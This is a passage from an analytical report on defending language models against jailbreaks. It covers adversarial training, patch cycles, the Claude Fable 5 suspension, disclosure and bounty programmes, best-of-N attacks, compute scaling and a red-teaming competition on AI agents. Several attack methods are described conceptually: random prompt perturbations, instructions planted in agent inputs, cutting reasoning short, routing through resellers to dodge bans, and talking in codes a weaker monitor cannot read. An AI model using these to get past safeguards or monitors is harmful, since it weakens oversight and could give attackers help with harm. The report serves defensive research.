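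The model failed far more than 0.05% of the time on the withheld attacks and tasks, which are a better test of whether the protection extends to new ones. Those failure rates overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers chose attacks that had worked before, and scoring errors may have made a perfect result impossible. The perfect score against attacks written by people is less impressive than it looks, because those attacks were a fixed test set written against earlier models.

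The competition scenarios come closest to an adaptive test, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the remaining success rate at about 3.8%, which is high enough to matter when attackers can retry. But OpenAI tested the model without the other safeguards it has in normal use.

A more serious reason for doubt is that GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red attacked it without further training. In Go, each defender looked strongest at this stage, winning over 95% of its games. Its weaknesses became obvious only after researchers trained an attacker against it. GPT-5.6 might do much better than the Go defenders against an attacker trained to beat it, but these results don't show whether it would.

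They also don't show that the method works equally well for jailbreaks. GPT-Red's training included some, but Wallace and colleagues say that it had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks that use images. Those gaps matter a great deal for biological misuse, where an attacker may need a long conversation.

### Evidence that would settle more

In a convincing test, the developer would choose several families of attack before training, remove every example of them from the training data, and keep any automated attacker from using them during training. Afterwards, the developer would report the success rate for each family separately, along with the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

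An attack's name or appearance is a poor guide to how much it differs from another. Two jailbreaks with different names may wrap the same plain request, and two ring attacks that look alike to a person may be quite different to a Go program. It would help to withhold families that differ in how they work, such as disguising a request, splitting it into parts or building up to it over a long conversation.

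Then someone who had no part in building the defence would attack the finished version. They would need enough access and time to train or design a new attack, and would report how much of each they used. If the new attacker succeeded about as often as the old one, the developer would have good evidence that the defence generalises beyond the attacks it was trained on. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, at least separates the two questions, testing defences first with non-adaptive attacks and then with adaptive ones.

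The obvious next experiment is to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, or to train a new attacker from a different starting model, and see how far the 3.8% rises.

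## Whether patches keep pace with new jailbreaks

If training leaves gaps, a developer can still close each one after somebody finds it. The formal game in the first section ended with the attacker's move, but in a commercial service the defender and attacker keep taking turns. Whether patches keep pace depends largely on how long each jailbreak stays usable and how soon the next one appears.

### The repair cycle

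Before a developer can patch a jailbreak, someone has to discover it. A researcher may report it to the developer the same day, but a criminal may tell nobody. To catch the criminal, the developer has to search its records, so it must have kept them. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. In a statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company said this policy "carries real costs" with customers.

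If an outsider finds the jailbreak, the report has to reach someone at the company who can act on it. Staff then try to reproduce the attack and judge how serious it is, but public claims often include little evidence to help them. Shortly after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its safeguards and posted screenshots as evidence. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak. A screenshot can't show whether an answer is correct, whether a weaker model would have given it too, or whether the technique would work again. In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak that would be hard to patch, but this remains unverified.

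Next the developer builds the repair. If the fix is urgent, this will usually mean retraining a classifier and not the model itself.

The developer should also check the new classifier for false refusals, using a sample large enough to detect a real increase. Suppose a patch doubles the rate of false refusals from 0.05% to 0.1%. A sample of 10,000 harmless requests would contain about five false refusals at the old rate and ten at the new one, too few to tell the two rates apart reliably. With 100,000 requests, the counts would be about 50 and 100, a clear difference. A large company can collect that many ordinary requests quickly, but it takes longer to collect enough from a small group, such as security researchers, who may suffer most from the patch.

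The last step is release, which may mean updating the company's own services and checking that the patch works wherever else customers use the model.

### How long the system stays open

Suppose someone finds a new universal jailbreak every *G* days, and each one stays usable for *U* days until a patch closes it. If the openings don't overlap, the system is open for this share of the time:

$$\text{share of time open} = \frac{U}{G}$$

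| Situation | Gap between jailbreaks | Each stays usable for | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow repair | 60 days | 15 days | 25% |
| Fast repair | 60 days | 3 days | 5% |
| Fast repair with a more general patch | 120 days | 3 days | 2.5% |
| Fast repair, but one jailbreak in ten stays secret for 90 days | 60 days | 11.7 days on average | About 18% |

The more general patch in the third row also blocks closely related attacks, so the attacker needs twice as long to find a new one.

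The model assumes that each patch works completely and opens no new weakness. It also assumes that jailbreaks appear at regular intervals. If they appeared at random, some would be unpatched at the same time, and the 25% would fall only to about 22%.

The first three rows depend much more heavily on the assumption that the developer learns of every jailbreak. The last row instead assumes that one jailbreak in ten stays secret for 90 days, which removes most of the benefit of fast repair.

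The time a jailbreak stays usable includes the days before the developer learns of it. If 12 of the 15 days in the first row pass before then, the repair takes three. Cutting those three days to one would reduce the time open from 25% to just under 22%. A developer in that position would gain more from better monitoring than from faster repairs.

How much these percentages matter depends on how often the attacker needs help. A fraudster who needs it every day goes without it 95% of the time under fast repair. Someone who needs help for only one afternoon can wait for the next working jailbreak, which in the second row is never more than 57 days away, as long as he hears about it before it is patched.

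The model also makes sense only for systems in which new jailbreaks are rare. FAR.AI's expert built 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so a patch that stopped one of them would leave 384. The developer would need a much stronger safeguard before repair times mattered.

Very skilled attackers may find new jailbreaks in quick succession, even against a strong system. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's launch. Some took only hours to develop. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks it had received before release. No company that takes three days to make each repair can keep ahead of a team like that, although criminals without the team's skills and access would presumably need longer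 to find jailbreaks.

Some old jailbreaks keep working across several generations of models. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, tried the attacks in its catalogue on successive Claude models. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, whose suspension cut the test short. Anthropic was improving, but some already catalogued attacks still worked on its newest model. The counts don't show how much harm each attack could do, and 0DIN also promotes a scanner for such tests.

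### Learning from one example

A patch can lengthen the gap between jailbreaks only if it also stops the attacker's next variation. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could build such a patch after seeing very few attacks. They gave a defence one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote 1,000 variations on each example, imitating its style but asking for other harmful things.

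Peng and colleagues tried five ways of using this material. The best was to retrain an input classifier on the variations and a set of harmless requests. They tested it in front of GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. On average, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded by 99.6% for new attacks of the same six kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions, which might use a different code or a longer prompt.

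Most of the improvement came from the variations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on only the original examples, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting the same and altered kinds together. With 1,000 variations of each kind, about 1.3% did. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules to filter out the attacks. These rules worked well against the same kinds of attack but considerably less well against altered ones, as one would expect of a patch that matches wording.

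False refusals rose only slightly with the retrained classifier. But Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its training data included harmless requests from the same collection they used to measure refusals, which probably kept the measured increase low.

The altered attacks were also a fixed test set, so no attacker studied the patched classifier and tried again. A fall of 93.6% means that an altered attack works about one-fifteenth as often as before. If it used to work on every second try, an attacker would now need about 30 tries instead of two, assuming the tries are independent. That is a nuisance, and account bans might make it a serious one, but an attacker could automate the tries and finish them in minutes.

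Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew how the developer generated its variations might design an attack with those variations in mind, but leave this for further research. The Go experiments are a discouraging precedent, since the ring attacker needed only a little extra training to beat KataGo's patch.

The method also requires the developer to recognise, after the event, a successful jailbreak that its safeguards missed. This is plausible, because a slow and expensive review can catch attacks that a fast classifier misses. The first few successes must also do limited harm, since the developer learns from them. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid repair may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious damage.

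### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented repair of a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, became a political dispute. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. It offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive security work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many security requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the classifiers would reach only those requests and none of the dangerous material.

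*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

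Shortly after five that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had switched off both models for everyone.

#### The government's reasons

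Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did cite legal powers, two of which the law firm Mayer Brown lists in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm says the government had never before used such powers to restrict access to an AI model.

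David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave another reason for the order, writing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026) quotes this account in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* and reports, citing an unnamed source, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says that nobody raised this suspicion during the talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion would still help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a flaw in Fable's safeguards is no obvious reason to restrict a separate model that already had fewer safeguards.

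Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the harshest account, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic told the outlet that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

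#### Whether it was a serious jailbreak

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

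Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and seemed to be the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that it didn't describe a bypass, because defenders make the same kind of requests every day and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the answers into working tests. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter and said that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

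It was a jailbreak by the definition used here, because Fable helped with something its safeguards had blocked when the researchers asked directly. There is little public evidence that it was serious. In their reported statements, the officials didn't identify anything Fable had done for the researchers that other models couldn't do.

But most of the evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic or someone it consulted. The test cases were also fairly easy, a mixture of known vulnerabilities and ones the researchers had planted. Weaker models can match a stronger one on easy cases but fall far behind on hard ones, so Anthropic's comparison doesn't show how much the same technique would have helped someone with a harder target.

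The government seems to have been more tolerant of OpenAI. Forkast points out that GPT-5.6 got a broad release even though UK AISI's jailbreaks of it may have been more severe than the one in Fable. But OpenAI had first limited the model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

#### The patch and its side effects

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included telling the government about malicious activity.

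The 99% figure covers one technique. Anthropic's post gives no success rate for altered versions, which would be more useful. It also gives no figure for the increase in false refusals, although Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining about restricted coding tasks and basic biology questions that the system wouldn't answer. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". She had predicted this in June, when she argued that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software.

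When the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If so, the patch did very little to limit attackers and mostly burdened ordinary programmers. The patch makes more sense if the technique could have unlocked greater abilities in Fable, though Anthropic says it did not.

The episode is a poor measure of how quickly a company can repair a safeguard, because the two sides spent the 19 days that Fable was unavailable negotiating as well as building a classifier. Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 doesn't measure repair speed either, since the company left its classifiers unchanged throughout. Switching a model off is the fastest repair available and works against every jailbreak, including unknown ones, but it has a false refusal rate of 100%. In this case, the shutdown lasted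 for most of the model's first three weeks.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Amazon had no trouble reaching Anthropic, but an independent researcher might. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

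In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, wrote to SpaceXAI's safety address with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted screenshots of instructions for building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Gleave has personal contacts at several companies and gets a better response. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper say that the companies dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't promise to fix it.

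Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because such repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this reply for the kinds of attack they studied. Google's position is easier to defend when an attack exploits something more general, such as the model's tendency to repair code. But even a company that needs months for a full repair would benefit from knowing about the problem sooner.

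Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help someone sue the developer for negligence. Some companies may therefore prefer not to know about those risks, and a cautious legal department has a reason to leave reports unanswered.

Bounties give people a reason to report what they find. The fraudster in the earlier example valued a jailbreak at $2,000, so a dependable bounty of $5,000 would be worth more to him than the fraud. But OpenAI and Anthropic require confidentiality agreements for their bounties on jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and similar weapons. Participants may not disclose their findings without permission, and Anthropic's rules apply even to jailbreaks it has already fixed. Companies also do their own grading of submissions, using criteria that participants can't see.

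Some secrecy is justified, because any attacker can use a jailbreak that is published before it is patched. Permanent secrecy can also do harm, because a universal jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and these agreements don't make clear whether the finder may warn the others. The first company can patch its model in three days while its competitors' models stay vulnerable for months. Researchers who dislike the terms may instead publish on social media, which makes the jailbreak available to every attacker at once.

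After the suspension, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the channel pays nothing and doesn't cover biology. Anthropic has also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and has worked with other companies to draft a common scale of jailbreak severity.

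Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and allow publication after a limited delay. Ordinary software has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing reports of flaws to the affected companies. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

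The proposed clearinghouse would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long each repair takes. Those are roughly the two numbers in the exposure model, and outsiders currently have to guess at both.

### Banning the people who find them

While a developer works on a patch, it can ban the accounts using the jailbreak, but anyone else who knows the technique can still use it.

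Resellers make bans less effective because they send many customers' requests through one account. Suppose an attacker searching for a jailbreak sends 200 requests and the classifier blocks 100. On his own account, a 50% refusal rate would be obvious. But suppose he goes through a reseller whose account sends a million requests a month. At a normal false refusal rate of 0.05%, the developer would expect about 500 blocked requests from that account. The attacker raises the total to 600, or 0.06%, which looks like an ordinary busy month. If the developer does notice, it can ban the reseller, which cuts off all its honest customers, or ask the reseller to find the attacker.

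The anonymous customer labels that Gleave proposes would restore the 50% figure, but they would not help if the reseller were dishonest, since it could give the attacker a new label every few requests. A developer could still hold the reseller responsible for the total, perhaps by requiring a larger deposit from resellers whose customers set off more classifiers than usual.

Stricter bans can also reduce the number of jailbreaks reported to the developer. Searching for jailbreaks usually breaks a company's terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover it. Researchers who expect to lose their accounts or face legal action have a reason not to report what they find, and unreported jailbreaks stay usable for longer. The developer could avoid some of this by registering researchers in advance and exempting their accounts from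 bans, as long as it also watches those accounts for misuse.

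## Which side gains more from computing power and stronger models

An attacker who keeps his account can keep trying, and he can use a program to automate the attempts. Defenders can also use computing power, to train a model against more attacks or to let it reason longer before it answers. Researchers have measured what each side gains by using more computing power, but mostly on models that were small or are now old.

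### Ten thousand tries at one request

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that takes almost no skill. A program makes small random changes to a harmful request and sends each new version until the model gives a harmful answer or the program reaches its limit of *N* attempts. It doesn't need access to the model's internals or use failed attempts to choose later ones. In a test with 159 requests, a single plain attempt worked on 0.6% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none with Gemini 1.5 Pro. With up to 10,000 attempts at each request, the attack worked on 78% of requests with Sonnet, 50% with Gemini and 89% with GPT-4o. A smaller run on GPT-4o, with up to 100 attempts per request, cost $9 and got harmful answers to half the requests.

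Hughes and colleagues found that one formula roughly described the results for many of the models:

$$-\ln S = a N^{-b}$$

Here *S* is the share of requests on which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. The left side is zero if every request gets an answer and about 3 if only 5% do. The number *a* is the left side's value after one attempt, and *b* sets how fast that value falls with further attempts.

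If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the left side. The table compares this safeguard with a stronger one, for which *a* is 6, and with an imaginary case in which every request has the same 5% chance of succeeding on every attempt.

| Attempts per request | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 | Same 5% chance for every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 10 | 22% | 4.9% | 40% |
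| 100 | 47% | 22% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 47% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 68% | Over 99.9% |

Under the formula, success rises much more slowly than it would if every request were equally easy, because the attacker gets answers to the easy requests early and then spends most of his attempts on the hard ones.

On a single attempt, the stronger safeguard looks 20 times better than the weaker one, but the attacker makes up nearly all of the difference with ten attempts. Real models seem to differ in much the same way. Hughes and colleagues found that *b* was similar for many of them while *a* varied widely, so some models were much harder to break on the first attempt, but repeated attempts raised the attacker's success at about the same rate.

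A better method can also greatly reduce the computing an attacker needs. Combining the random changes with another known attack cut the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of requests with Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

### How far to extend the curve

Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the result after many more, usually 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and were too low for the models that were easiest to break. This accuracy is fair support for extending the curve about tenfold when the requests are similar and the system is unchanged.

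Extrapolating much further is risky because the formula always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't describe a safeguard that blocks some requests no matter how often the attacker tries. If a safeguard always blocked a fifth of requests, the success rate could never pass 80%, but a researcher who stopped after 100 attempts, with a success rate of 47%, might see no sign of that limit.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the formula, reporting that success doesn't follow such a clean pattern. Other researchers had found that success rises faster after a very large number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited size of the test sets. Once an attacker has made enough attempts to succeed on the hardest request in a list of 159, there are no failures left to record, but a longer list might well have included harder requests.

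The attempts also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this requires some randomness, either in the attack or in the system under attack. If a model always picks the most likely next word, sending it the same prompt 500 times is nearly the same as sending it once, and Hughes and colleagues saw almost no gain from doing so. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends that researchers report the number of distinct responses divided by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

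Marking errors can also distort the curve. Hughes and colleagues' program stopped retrying a request as soon as its automatic marker reported success. When people later overruled the marker, the request counted as a failure even though further attempts might have worked. For some models, this made the curve flatten at high *N* even though the attack had not reached a limit.

The biggest omission in these experiments is that nobody banned the attacker. If a classifier blocks half of his attempts and the company closes his account after 100 blocks, he gets about 200 attempts. On the *a* = 3 curve, that gives him a 54% chance with a typical request, compared with 83% for 10,000 attempts. He also has to start again for the next request. When the researchers resent a prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time, so this attack lacks the reusability that makes a universal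 jailbreak so valuable.

### Computing for attack and for training

The defender's most direct use of computing power is adversarial training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie, Gleave and colleagues (2024) measured how much more computing power an attacker needs when the developer does more adversarial training. They used two families of open-weight models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classification, such as deciding whether an email was spam, because it is easy to agree on whether an attack on a classifier has worked.

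Without adversarial training, a larger model wasn't reliably safer. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters.

Training made models of every size harder to attack. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacker's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. But for any given model, when the developer doubled the computing spent on training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computing to keep the same success rate.

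Suppose, for example, that the compute an attacker needs rises with the square root of the compute the developer uses for training. If the attacker needs 10 units when the developer uses 100, then the attacker will need only 40 when the developer uses 1,600. The developer has to use 16 times as much compute to make the attack require four times as much.

Larger models shifted this relationship in the developer's favour. At the same level of training, attacking a larger model took more computing, partly because every attempt involves running the model. On a much larger model, 1,600 units of training might raise the computing needed for an attack to 2,000 units. Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers had the advantage at every size they tested, but that defenders might gain it in the long run if models keep growing and the trend continues. In the example, the developer would have to keep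 moving to larger models to stay ahead. If it stayed with this one and both sides kept adding computing, the attack would again take less computing than the defence once the developer had used more than 2,500 units.

These amounts of computing power are for attacks fitted to one input at a time. An attacker with a thousand inputs would need a thousand times as much, while the developer trains the model only once, so the comparison may overstate the attacker's advantage. It may also understate it, because the advantage grew when the attacker used an attack that was absent from training. Larger models resisted better than small ones when the researchers moved the attacking text slightly within the prompt, but no model resisted reliably when they moved it to the beginning.

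Howe and colleagues tested models that were tiny by current standards, with adversarial training as the only defence. Their results probably apply better to the small classifiers that guard a chatbot than to the chatbot itself. Howe and colleagues suggest repeating the measurements with several defences combined, which would be closer to how companies protect their models.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

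A developer can also use computing power when the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how long the models reasoned and gave them no special training against the attacks.

Longer reasoning helped the model resist attacks most when the rules were clear. In some tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore text that told it to give a different answer. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page where the attacker had planted instructions. In most of these tests, the attacker's chance of success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. A little reasoning sometimes increased that chance at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

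Longer reasoning did little to stop a program that reworded requests for harmful help. The program usually succeeded within a few attempts, often because it found a wording that didn't clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but still needs someone else to write the law. They also think their automatic grader was stricter than the model's own policy, so some of the attacks it counted as successful may not have broken that policy. Even so, the result suggests that reasoning time will help less in fields where the rules are ambiguous, such as computer security.

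Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (shortest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

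People needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Each average comes from only 20 successes and could easily be off by a fifth by chance, so the three middle levels are effectively tied. That doubling is useful but much smaller than the fortyfold difference in expert time that UK AISI measured between two models.

An attacker can also try to make the model stop reasoning early. Zaremba and colleagues found one way to do this that worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. They note that a developer can detect this attack by watching for unusually short reasoning.

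Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, but only if the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models easier to attack. Companies can hide the reasoning from users and still let their own monitor read it, as Gleave recommends. But Wu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning, and that models which use tools while they reason may remain vulnerable.

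Reasoning also seems to help most where a developer has already done other safety work. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning does more for models that are already robust. The paper argues that a model can more easily use reasoning to resist an attack when the parts of the attack resemble its training data. Adversarial training makes more attacks look familiar. When the researchers weakened the attacks so that the inputs looked more like ordinary data, less robust models also began to benefit from extra reasoning.

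### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Better models help both sides, since an attacker can have one model write attacks on another. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers were open-weight models whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The 29 targets ranged from a Llama model with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. Each attacker used up to four published methods and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured the share of requests on which the best method succeeded at least once.

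They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were generally harder to break. Success fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. If *A* is the attacker's score, *T* is the target's and *S* is the success rate, the typical relationship was

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S} = 1.73\left(\ln\frac{A}{1-A} - \ln\frac{T}{1-T}\right) - 0.79$$

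Panfilov and colleagues used this formula to forecast how well people will do against future models, assuming a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. The formula gives that person a 64% success rate against a model that scores 80%, 31% against one that scores 89.8%, 11% against one that scores 95% and under 1% against one that scores 99%.

The forecast is less reliable than these numbers make it look. The experiment had no human participants, and a test score is a poor measure of a person's ability to break safeguards. As Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, people learn from one success and apply the same method elsewhere. The formula is also very sensitive near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% widens the gap about as much as going from 66% to 80%, so a few badly written test questions could change the forecast a lot.

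Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect heavy safety training was the reason, although some of these models were known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Developers can therefore make a model safer than its capability would suggest, but the protection doesn't necessarily carry over to the next version.

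Panfilov and colleagues accept that their formula may not cover a model trained to attack others, such as GPT-Red. Among models without such training, attack success correlated more closely with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering. Persuasion may therefore be part of the skill, though a correlation can't establish that.

Automated attackers can do well without a strong model or an expensive grader. When Panfilov and colleagues changed the grader model, success within 25 attempts hardly changed, because the grader affected which prompt the attacker ranked first, not how good the prompts were. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes software that learns which known jailbreaks to choose. Even after the researchers removed the 60 most effective jailbreaks from its collection, the better versions succeeded about 50% of the time, averaged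 over 15 target models, compared with about 20% when choosing among the same jailbreaks at random.

### The agent competition of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition, run by Gray Swan and UK AISI, that was large enough to check whether more capable models resist human attackers better. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. Participants didn't know which model they faced, but they saw at once whether an attack had worked and could revise it.

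The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools and released them in four weekly waves. In one scenario, an agent that managed medical records had to keep each patient's file private. Participants could attack the agent directly in conversation or plant instructions in material it read. A program judged the results, and people from UK AISI could review appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to break the agents' rules and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. The paper's main success rates are higher because they are per user session, which might contain several messages.

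| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks | Planted instructions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| A harmful goal that overrides the agent's rules | 7.0% | Not tested | 7.0% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Gray Swan's *AI Red Teaming* reports that planted instructions worked nearly five times as often as direct attacks, and that every model eventually failed in every scenario. The best models failed about 1.5% of the time and the worst over 6%, presumably measured per attempt rather than per session. Claude models were the most resistant. OpenAI's o3 may have looked weaker than it was because it joined late, when participants had had weeks of practice.

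The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of them. These models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the competition. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses.

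### Capability and targeted investment

UK AISI compared the models' resistance to the selected attacks with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but capability explained less than 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but wasn't proportionally harder to break. Resistance differed greatly between o3-mini and o4-mini, although their capabilities were similar. Extra reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant but hardly helped o3-mini.

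This may not contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who found that capability mattered a great deal. Their targets ranged from very weak models to very strong ones, while the competition included only leading models, and a relationship is harder to see within a narrow range. Their attackers were programs with limited abilities, whereas the competition's participants were people who had weeks to improve. The competition's sample was also small. If UK AISI used all 19 models, an R² of 0.097 could easily be due to chance, but the data wouldn't rule out a moderately strong link either.

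Davies concludes that safeguards have improved mainly because companies invested in them, for example by adding classifiers or extra training. He hasn't seen evidence that the main cause is smarter models understanding what an attacker is doing and refusing, which he recalls people thought might happen when he started. His team took much longer to break a single model on biology than on other topics, which supports his conclusion because the model's general capability can't explain the difference.

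Greater capability can create a new weakness. According to UK AISI, an attacker may be able to converse with a strong model in a language or code that a weaker monitor can't interpret. A developer who upgrades the model may therefore have to upgrade its monitor too.

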